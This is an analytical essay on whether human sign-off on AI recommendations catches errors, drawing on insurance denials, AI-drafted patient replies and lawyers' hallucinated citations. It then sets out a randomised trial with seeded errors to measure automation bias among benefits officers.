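The case may produce better evidence. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, about the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors (*Order*, 2026). The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

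If an insurer wrongly denies coverage, patients and their families bear the cost. The lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, was a 91-year-old man with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care.

The complaint in the lawsuit bases the widely reported 90% error rate for nH Predict on the share of appealed denials that patients won, and it alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 denials would not be reviewed on appeal. If people mostly appeal when they have a strong case, the true error rate could be far below 90%. But many people who are too ill or tired to appeal may have equally strong cases, so a low appeal rate does not show that the other denials were sound.

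The court's order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it combines the effects of several changes. It also can't show what the physicians' sign-off contributed, unless the rules on who had to approve a denial changed at the same time.

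### Clinicians who approve AI-drafted replies

Some clinics use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician edits or approves each draft before sending it. The clinician can usually see the patient's message and medical record, and so can check far more than a Cigna doctor with a batch of denials could.

Time is the main constraint on checking drafts. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* puts a primary care doctor's usual load at about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half each day, or an average of 36 seconds to read each message, look up anything necessary and deal with it. Many messages need less, but a doctor who opened the record for every draft would soon fall behind. The drafts are meant to save time, and a thorough check uses up some of that saving.

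Doctors also can't rely on a draft's style to reveal a mistake. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals assessed 20 replies, half written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. They rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and easier to read, but not significantly different in accuracy. Newer models write more fluently than GPT-3.5.

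Some of the errors are rare but serious. The same review describes how Tse and colleagues tested GPT-4 on messages from patients aged 12 to 17 and from adults writing on their behalf. The model recognised that an adult was writing only 76% of the time. In fewer than 1% of cases, it disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. If a doctor approved 50 such drafts a day, a disclosure would appear at most about once every two days. It would be easy to miss after a week of good drafts, and the teenager's confidentiality would then be breached despite the doctor's approval.

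A clinic's message log can record whether the doctor changed a draft, but an unedited draft may have been good. To learn how many bad drafts doctors approve, researchers need to know in advance which drafts are bad. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues gave primary care doctors drafts with planted errors.

### Lawyers who sign filings with invented cases

Lawyers have repeatedly filed documents citing cases that a language model made up, although sign-off should have a better chance of working in court. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing certifies that its legal claims are "warranted by existing law". The lawyer can look up every cited case, the opposing side has a strong reason to find mistakes, and a judge can punish the person who signed.

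Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which the defendant's lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. If looking up a case takes two minutes, he could have checked all 60 in two hours. After the court questioned the brief, he filed two more documents with false citations. The judge entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

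The latest count of such cases is 2,334, from a worldwide database that the researcher Damien Charlotin maintains (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin counts court decisions that find or imply that someone relied on invented material, and a few in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. He does not try to count every false citation in court filings.

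Most of the American entries involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 such entries in October, along with 587 involving lawyers. The entries for lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. These counts do not show that lawyers are more careful, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group made. Self-represented people also have to sign their filings, so their entries do not show what would happen without sign-off.

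Lawyers who are caught do not always face a large penalty. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38. In November 2026, however, the Ohio Supreme Court suspended a lawyer indefinitely, according to WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026). Her misconduct included citing four invented cases and making false statements when a judge asked where they had come from.

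Judges often punish lawyers for how they respond to being caught, as well as for failing to check. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. This encourages honesty afterwards, but it also lets lawyers reduce the penalty for not checking by apologising promptly.

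A second signature does not always help. Charlotin lists a Georgia case in which both a prosecutor and a judge relied on fabricated citations. The state's Supreme Court set aside the trial court's order and sent the case back.

### Have certification orders reduced false citations?

Some judges have responded by requiring another signature. Bloomberg Government counts around 40 judges outside the bankruptcy courts who have issued standing orders about AI. Under one order quoted by the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026), parties who use AI to write part of a filing must declare that they have verified that part, including its citations.

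*Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (Ryan Walter, National Law Review, 2026) argues that such orders are not working. It points out that Rule 11 already requires much the same promise, so a lawyer who ignores one will probably ignore the other. As evidence, it cites more than 1,500 American cases in three years, over 650 of them in 2026.

The argument is plausible, but those totals can't support it because they combine courts that have certification orders with courts that don't. No published comparison of the two appears to exist, and a simple one could mislead. Judges may issue an order because they have just found an invented case, and may then look more carefully for others. Their courts could therefore report more false citations even if the order made lawyers more careful.

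Certification could help by reminding lawyers, just before they file, that AI invents cases. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, a warning about the AI's error rate made people less likely to follow its mistakes. But a lawyer who files every week can paste the same certificate into each document, and there is little reason to expect it to work as a warning for long.

Courts have taken different approaches to certification. Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court in *Fletcher*, considered but decided against a certification rule for its whole region. The Florida Supreme Court replaced various local certification orders with one statewide rule, according to National Law Review. Judicature criticises some of the judges' orders for being vague about which technologies they cover.

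Walter would instead make lawyers attach a copy of every case they cite, so that the filing system could reject any citation without one. Lawyers would usually have to look for the source to do this, as the benefits officer would if asked which document confirms the income figure. The rule would stop most invented cases, but a lawyer could still misdescribe or misquote a real case they had attached. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors that classed 53% as invented cases, 26% as misdescriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations.

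Charlotin's quarterly counts have fallen in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models. However, *Who Checks the Citations?* (June 2026) found that invented citations were not consistently becoming rarer across OpenAI's GPT models. Lawyers may also be checking more after reading about others being punished, or judges may be mentioning the problem less often now that it is familiar. The most recent figures could still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

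A falling count can't show that sign-off or certification has started to work, because better models may have made the courts safer without anyone improving at review.

### Why failures under sign-off do not show that it has no effect

Every lawyer in Charlotin's database had a duty to check, so each entry shows that the duty failed at least once. The entries alone can't show whether the duty helps, because that depends on how many invented cases lawyers would cite without it.

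The database can't show how many invented cases lawyers catch before signing, because a lawyer who deletes one has no reason to tell anyone. Suppose that language models put an invented case into 1,000 draft briefs, lawyers remove it from 950 of them before signing, and judges notice the remaining 50. The database gains 50 entries, although review has removed 95% of the errors. It would also gain 50 entries if only 50 drafts contained an invented case, lawyers checked nothing, and judges noticed them all.

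The same is true in the other settings. A doctor who corrects a draft message sends only the corrected version. If a coordinator ignores a short estimate and extends a patient's cover, the patient has no reason to sue. Even where software stores the change, few organisations record whether the reviewer was fixing an error or only preferred different wording.

The failures that become public are also unrepresentative. Journalists look for striking cases, and lawyers bring class actions where they expect many victims. Among court filings, false citations are easier to prove than most bad arguments, and easier to find in some courts than in others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that most American cases take place in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the legal database it searched. Charlotin himself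 thinks there are not many cases, all things considered.

This selection can make sign-off look worse or better than it is. Readers hear about the lawyer who checked nothing, but not about the thousands who checked properly. They also don't hear about wrongly denied care that patients paid for themselves, or false citations that neither the other side nor the judge noticed.

The Cigna documents cover all the denials that doctors signed through PXDX in the period, whether or not anyone complained, so they are more informative than a collection of failures. An average of 1.2 seconds per denial makes it very hard to believe that the doctors were examining individual files. But we can't tell from this average how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Cigna's list might have been right about most of them, and a doctor who spent ten minutes on each file might have agreed.

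### What a low override rate can mean

A benefits officer who changes only 2% of the system's recommendations may be deferring to it, or the system may be very good. Managers and regulators who judge reviewers by how often they override the system may be unable to tell which is true. In the invented figures below, three offices each handle 1,000 recommendations and override 20 of them.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
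|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 180 | 40 |

Override rates would not distinguish Office A, where reviewers make no mistakes, from Office B, where they miss nine errors out of ten, or Office C, where they do more harm than good.

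A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. The doctors who overrode 92% of drug-interaction alerts may have been careless, or the software may have produced too many useless alerts. A minimum rate would not help, because officers could meet it the way Office C does.

Following a recommendation can also make the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose nH Predict estimates a 17-day stay for a patient who needs 25 days. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 and the patient goes home, the recorded stay matches the estimate. An auditor who compared estimates with actual stays would find little difference, even if many patients had left too early.

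Appeals provide some outside evidence, but only about people who appeal. An organisation could learn more from the outside auditor suggested earlier, who decides a random sample of cases from the file alone. A sample of 100 accepted recommendations would contain about 18 errors on average in Office B and none in Office A.

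## What would a controlled test of sign-off have to measure, and how could it be run?

An outside audit can estimate how many wrong recommendations an office accepts, but it can't show whether the office would accept more of them without a sign-off rule. To find that out, someone would have to compare similar reviewers working under different rules. No published study appears to have done this with AI recommendations in a real workplace.

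The missing trial would show reviewers recommendations from the same AI system while they did their ordinary jobs. Researchers would randomly require some reviewers to sign or give reasons, and would know which recommendations were wrong. Tao and colleagues came close to this design with students, but the students' choices had no consequences. Insurance and court records cover real decisions but have no comparison group.

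### What have workplace experiments tested?

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 68 of the trials took place in real working conditions. The review covers trials that compare people with and without an algorithm's help. It would exclude a trial that gave everyone the AI and varied only the sign-off rule, so we can't conclude from the review that nobody has run one.

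Employers have experimented with human review of live decisions. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices and managers can override it. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues blocked some of these overrides at random. Profits rose when they blocked overrides that a company formula had predicted would do badly. When they blocked all overrides, revenue fell and profits did not change significantly. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) describes a similar test at a car-parts retailer, where overrides lowered profits in general but raised them for products whose sales were still growing.

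These experiments measured the value of overrides, not whether approval makes people more careful. At Zalando, a second manager accepted or rejected price changes in batches that could include thousands of products, but the researchers did not vary this approval step.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports an experiment closer to the benefits officer's situation. Counsellors at a European public employment agency had to keep or override an algorithm's assessment of each jobseeker. But all of them had that duty, and the experiment varied only whether the assessment came with an explanation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Some supervised an AI agent and others handled the same kind of chat themselves, so the experiment tested the agent and its supervision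 together.

The most relevant workplace evidence is about accountability. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images into categories. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch to it. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker had been and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

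Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the rest, and were less accurate (76.4% against 79.1%). They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers without getting more of them right, and they became no better at choosing when to switch. They only relied on the AI less, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them on expected accuracy.

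Their worry was reasonable. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, and they lowered a colleague's rating slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer.

Visible accountability made the freelancers follow the AI less, but it seems to have had the opposite effect on American judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. The effect disappeared soon after the vote, and the rate of misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. Neither the freelancers' decisions nor the judges' clearly improved, which a trial of sign-off would miss if it measured only how often people agree with the AI.

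### What should the trial measure?

The main outcome should be how often reviewers accept flawed recommendations. The trial must also measure how often they reject sound ones, to tell whether they have become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious of the AI.

Suppose a benefits system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are flawed. Officers begin by accepting 65% of the flawed recommendations and 81% of the sound ones, the same rates as the students who only had to click. The table shows two rules that each reduce acceptance of flawed recommendations by 15 percentage points. The "suspicion" rule also reduces acceptance of sound recommendations by 15 points, while the "discrimination" rule leaves it unchanged.

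| Per 1,000 recommendations | Before | Suspicion | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed recommendations accepted | 32.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 180.5 | 323 | 180.5 |
| Correct decisions | 787 | 652 | 794.5 |
| Override rate | 19.8% | 34.8% | 20.6% |

Each rule stops 7.5 more errors, but the suspicion rule also makes officers reject 142.5 more sound recommendations, or 19 for every error it stops. An agency should want that rule only if it thinks accepting a flawed recommendation does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. Override rates are ambiguous, and they would make the suspicion rule look more effective even though it is worse.

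Overriding an algorithm is also often a mistake in practice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random.

The trial would have to record how serious the errors are as well as how many there are. Wrongly refusing a claimant's whole income does more harm than underpaying her by $5, and a rule that caught only small errors could look good in a simple count. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends that studies of human review measure error severity, decision time and how often people correct the system. The benefits agency should also measure time in the queue, because if officers spend longer on each file, claimants further back are harmed by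 waiting longer for their money.

Even accepting a wrong recommendation does not prove automation bias. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that counting acceptances can't separate people who relied on the AI from people who would have reached the same answer alone. Suppose officers refuse 65% of back-pay claims when they see a wrong recommendation to refuse, and 20% when they see no recommendation. The recommendation then accounts for the difference of 45 percentage points. If a sign-off rule reduced those figures to 55% and 10%, the difference would still be 45 points. The rule would have made officers more careful in general, which is worth having, but it would not have reduced their reliance on the AI.

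To measure this gap, the agency could hide the recommendation on a few of each officer's files. It could instead ask officers for their own answer before showing them the recommendation and count how often they switch, as Almog did with the freelancers. But deciding first is an intervention too, so the trial would be testing sign-off in an unusual setting.

### Which versions of sign-off should it compare?

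A trial that compared sign-off with no sign-off would not show an agency which part of sign-off had worked. The five arms below (an arm is a group of participants who work under the same rule) separate the parts by changing one thing at a time.

| Arm | What the officer has to do | Compare with | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded decision only | Click "pay" or "refuse" | | |
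| Named sign-off | Also approve the decision under their own name | Recorded decision only | The signature |
| Reasons for every decision | Sign, and give a reason for agreeing or disagreeing | Named sign-off | Writing reasons |
| Reasons for overrides only | Sign, and give a reason only for disagreeing | Reasons for every decision | Making agreement the easier choice |
| Sign-off with announced audits | Sign, knowing that an auditor will ask about one decision in fifty | Named sign-off | Expecting to be questioned |

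In the first arm, the software would still log who clicked what, as it does in nearly every office. The signature might therefore add very little, but that would be a fair result.

The screens should otherwise look the same. If the form for written reasons also displayed the claimant's documents more clearly, the agency could not tell whether the reasons or the display had helped. An agency with enough staff could add a sixth group who summarize the claimant's request in writing, to separate the effect of giving reasons from that of the extra time spent writing.

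The audits have to happen, and they should cover decisions in which the officer agreed with the system as well as overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing both. If auditors questioned only overrides, the fifth arm would repeat the bias built into the fourth.

### How could an agency plant errors safely?

To know which recommendations are wrong, researchers can use seeded errors, which are known wrong recommendations placed among the real ones.

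The agency could start with closed claims for which a panel of experienced officers has determined the correct outcome. It would change the names and dates, attach a wrong recommendation and put the file in an officer's queue. The software would record the officer's decision and stop the case before any letter or payment went out, so the test would not affect any claimant.

Copies of closed claims are good enough when the answer is in the file, as it is in the back-pay case, where the file includes the employer's letter. Putting a wrong recommendation on a live claim would be more realistic, because the officer could telephone the claimant, but it would delay the claimant's payment, and a software fault could send out the wrong decision.

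The seeded errors should resemble mistakes the system makes. If researchers planted only absurd ones, such as a pension for a six-year-old, officers would catch them under any rule. Some seeded errors should be missing flags instead of wrong recommendations. The agency also needs test files with sound recommendations, both to measure unnecessary rejections and so that an officer who recognises a test file can't assume it contains an error.

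Errors should also be much rarer than in the student experiment, where half the suggestions were flawed. An officer with sixty files a day handles about 7,200 in 120 working days. With twenty seeded errors, the officer would see one in every 360 files, or roughly one every six working days.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software, recommends tracking over time what share of seeded faults reviewers catch, and using seeded faults as practice to keep reviewers checking. This practice is sensible in an office, but in a trial the seeded errors could make every group more careful, so officers should get no feedback on them until the trial ends. Even without feedback, officers who know that test files exist may do better in all five arms than they would in an office without such files.

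The trial should also have outsiders re-examine a random sample of real decisions without knowing which arm the officer was in. If a rule helped officers catch planted errors but did not reduce the number of real errors, the planted errors were probably a poor imitation of real ones.

### Why should the trial randomise people instead of files?

The software could easily decide at random, file by file, whether an officer has to give a reason. Every officer would then work under both rules, so differences between careful and careless officers wouldn't distort the comparison. But an officer who opens the employer's letter to write a reason on one file may get into the habit and also open it on files that don't require one. The comparison would then understate the requirement's effect.

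Wang and Baiocchi calculate how large this problem can be in trials of AI assistance itself. In one of their models, people agree with the algorithm more as they get used to it. Suppose the algorithm is right 95% of the time, and getting used to it fully raises agreement by 20 percentage points. In a long trial that gives people its help on a random half of their decisions, the error in the estimated effect on accuracy approaches

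(1 − 0.5) × (2 × 0.95 − 1) × 20 = 9 percentage points.

The trial would understate the benefit because people who get help only half the time never become fully used to it. Randomising officers avoids this because each officer follows the same rule on every file.

Officers also talk to one another. Someone who has to name a supporting document for each decision may mention that the system keeps miscounting back pay, and colleagues in other arms will then look for that error. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole groups or sites where people influence each other. Only 11 of the 274 trials in their review did this. Teams that share a manager or eat together should probably have the same rule.

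Chatbots are another source of contamination, because officers who must write sixty reasons a day may paste each file into one and ask it for the reason. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to monitor such unauthorised use, and to analyse people mainly in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they complied. This is the right comparison for an agency, because officers would evade a real rule in the same ways.

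For the same reason, the trial should keep officers who approve files unusually fast, even though the recruitment experiment excluded such people. The agency should keep the same version of the AI throughout. If the supplier fixed the back-pay problem in the third month, officers would have different errors to catch from then on.

### How would a trial detect habituation?

People may read a form carefully when it is new but stop reading it by the hundredth time. In the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median number of decisions per person was 28, and the benefits officer would make that many in the first morning. Only 51 of the 274 trials examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the help ended.

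Their paper defines several effects of AI assistance over time, and these definitions also work for a sign-off rule. The immediate effect in a given week is the difference between officers who first get the rule that week and officers who have never had it. The habituation effect is the difference between officers who have had the rule since the start and those who first get it that week. The two add up to the global effect, which is the difference between officers who have always had the rule and officers who never have.

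Suppose that in week 26, officers without the sign-off rule accept 65% of seeded errors, officers working under it for the first time accept 50%, and officers who have worked under it for six months accept 62%.

- Immediate effect: 50 − 65 = −15 percentage points
- Habituation effect: 62 − 50 = +12 points
- Global effect: 62 − 65 = −3 points

A one-day experiment would show a fall of about 15 points, but an agency that kept the rule would see a fall of about three. The agency would also learn that the rule can work on people new to it, so rotating the form's questions might be worth trying.

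The design needs the officers who start in week 26 because they face the same claims that week as everyone else. Comparing the first month with the sixth would not be enough, because other things change too, such as officers gaining experience or a new benefit that may bring harder claims.

In Wang and Baiocchi's full design, which they call a "stepped double wedge", some people have the treatment throughout, some never have it, some start late and others stop early. Those who stop early show what effect remains after the treatment ends. For sign-off, that could be a lasting habit of opening the letter, or officers could check less than ever once nobody asks them to sign. In a trial with three periods, their formula would assign about 22% of officers to never have the rule, 19% to always have it, 34% to start late and 25% to stop early.

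The design needs many people because it splits them into many groups. In simulations of growing automation bias where habits carried over strongly, it took more than about 175 decision-makers for the design to estimate the average effect more accurately than randomising by decision. Where habits carried over weakly, it took more than about 3,700. With fewer people, an agency could run ordinary parallel groups for six months and have some officers start late. Six months may still be too short, since Kentucky's bail reform lost much of its effect over several years.

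### How many reviewers would it need?

Suppose the agency wants to detect a fall in the acceptance of seeded errors from 65% to 55%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (5% significance). The usual formula for the number of decisions in each arm is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.65 − 0.55)² ≈ 373.

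That would be enough if each decision came from a different officer. Twenty decisions by one officer carry less information than twenty by different people, because some officers accept nearly everything and others check nearly everything. American Constitution Society (2018) describes "tremendous variation" among judges in Kentucky and Virginia in how closely they followed risk recommendations.

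A within-reviewer correlation of 0.3 would mean that officers' underlying acceptance rates vary considerably, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. With 20 seeded errors per officer, the trial then needs 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7 times as many decisions as it would if they were all independent (the design effect). It therefore needs about 2,500 decisions per arm, or 125 officers. The table shows how the number of officers needed changes with the number of seeded errors each one sees.

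| Seeded errors per officer | Design effect | Officers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 164 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 138 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 125 |
| 40 | 12.7 | 118 |

If each officer sees 40 seeded errors instead of 20, each arm needs only seven fewer officers. Using five instead of 20 requires 39 more officers per arm but makes the test files much harder to notice. If the agency mainly wants to know what happens in the sixth month, only that month's errors count, so an officer who sees 20 spread evenly over six months contributes three or four.

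The trial would need 625 officers, with 125 in each of its five arms. If it randomised teams of ten officers instead of individuals, and the correlation between team-mates' scores were 0.05, each arm would need about 181 officers, or 18 or 19 teams. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which would raise the number per arm from 125 to about 212, before any allowance for teams.

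Showing that a rule does not make officers reject more sound recommendations is even harder. With 20 known sound recommendations per officer and the same correlation, ruling out a five-percentage-point fall in acceptance from 81% would take about 324 officers per arm. Yet in the example of 1,000 recommendations, a five-point fall would mean rejecting 47.5 more sound ones, while a ten-point improvement on the flawed ones would stop only five errors. A trial planned only around flawed recommendations could therefore make a rule look successful while missing a much larger increase in wrongly rejected recommendations.

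Testing officers before the rule begins would reduce the number needed for the trial. If their scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier scores roughly halves the required sample, to about 64 officers per arm for flawed recommendations and 165 for sound ones. The agency would have to run test files for some months first, which would also let it estimate the within-reviewer correlation instead of guessing. If that correlation were 0.1, the trial would need only about 54 officers per arm to detect the ten-point fall, even without this adjustment.

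Few agencies could fill five arms on their own. A smaller agency could begin with named sign-off, reasons for every decision and announced audits, and leave the other arms to another agency that used the same test files. It should specify its most important comparison in advance, because one of several comparisons may look significant by chance.

### What if the law requires sign-off?

The officer takes part in the decision in all five arms. But where the law requires a named person's approval, as it does for medical denials in many American states, the agency or insurer could not use the arm without a signature.

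A test could still compare forms of sign-off, such as a signature alone and a signature plus the name of a supporting document. This would not show whether a signature is better than none, but an organisation that has to collect signatures anyway would benefit more from knowing which form works best.

Researchers could also test a new duty by staggering its introduction. California's rule on corroborating dismissals starts on 1 July 2027, so a large employer could randomly choose some sites to adopt it months early. Seeding errors would be difficult because managers know their own staff and would notice an invented worker, so the employer would need outsiders to re-examine a sample of real cases instead. Once the duty applied everywhere, there would be no sites without it for comparison, so this design would provide little evidence about habituation.

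If random assignment is impossible, researchers may be able to use a threshold instead. For example, if an agency started requiring written reasons for refusing claims worth more than $5,000 a year, researchers could compare claims just above and just below that amount, before and after the change, much as Albright did with the cut-off between moderate-risk and high-risk defendants in Kentucky. They would need the earlier claims because other things may already change at $5,000, such as the seniority of the officer.

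Albright also looked at defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, for whom the algorithm's score gave judges no new information. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, which suggests that the recommendation itself affected decisions. A benefits agency could run a similar check on claims so simple that writing a reason should reveal nothing new to the officer. If decisions on those claims changed as much as decisions on the others, the requirement was probably affecting officers' willingness to disagree more than their knowledge of the file. Someone would still have to find out which decisions were wrong, because a threshold shows only that decisions changed.

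### Is it fair to test officers and claimants like this?

Secretly testing employees with false files could damage their trust in the agency. The agency could tell all officers that some files over the next year will be tests, without saying which, and ask for their consent. Almog registered the freelancer experiment in advance and debriefed the workers afterwards. One of the 450 then withdrew their data. Those workers had taken a single half-hour job, whereas benefits officers depend on their employer and may find it hard to refuse.

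Managers should not see how individual officers did on the test files. Otherwise every arm would in effect include an audit, and comparing the other arms with the audit arm would no longer show the effect of auditing. Auditors in that arm should select real decisions to review.

The trial must also protect claimants. When outsiders find a real claim that an officer wrongly refused, the agency has to pay it at once, even if the officer isn't told about the error until later. The researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference in wrong refusals would make them stop an arm. The arm that requires reasons only for overrides is the most likely to reach that limit.

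Introducing one untested rule everywhere exposes all claimants to the risk of a less careful officer. An agency may be uneasy about a trial that leaves some claimants with such an officer, but nobody yet knows which group that would be.

### Which results would support or refute the claim?

The agency should write down in advance what it will conclude from each result. It might decide that a rule is worth having if it reduces the acceptance of flawed recommendations by at least five percentage points after six months. It would also have to decide how large a fall in the acceptance of sound recommendations it could tolerate.

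| Result after six months | What it would mean for the claim |
|---|---|
| Officers accept fewer flawed recommendations and about as many sound ones | Supports it for this task and this form of sign-off |
| Acceptance of flawed recommendations falls at first, then recovers | Limits it to new or regularly renewed requirements |
| Only officers who expect audits improve | Supports accountability, but not the signature |
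| Officers catch errors that the file contradicts, but not missing flags | Limits it to commission errors |
| Acceptance of flawed and sound recommendations falls by similar amounts | Refutes better discrimination, since officers have become more suspicious |
| Officers accept more flawed recommendations than before | Refutes it, and suggests that the rule does harm |

A finding of no significant difference would not refute the claim. With 125 officers per arm, the 95% confidence interval would extend about seven percentage points either side of the estimate, so even if the estimate were zero, a useful improvement of five points would still be possible. Reliably detecting an improvement of that size would take about 490 officers per arm with 20 seeded errors each, or about 250 if the agency had also tested them beforehand and their scores before and during the trial had a correlation of 0.7.

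A clear result in one agency also might not hold in other workplaces. Benefits officers can open the employer's letter, while Cigna's doctors had about a second for each denial in a batch. Even if writing down reasons helped the officers, an insurer could not assume it would help its doctors unless they had the patient's records and time to read them.
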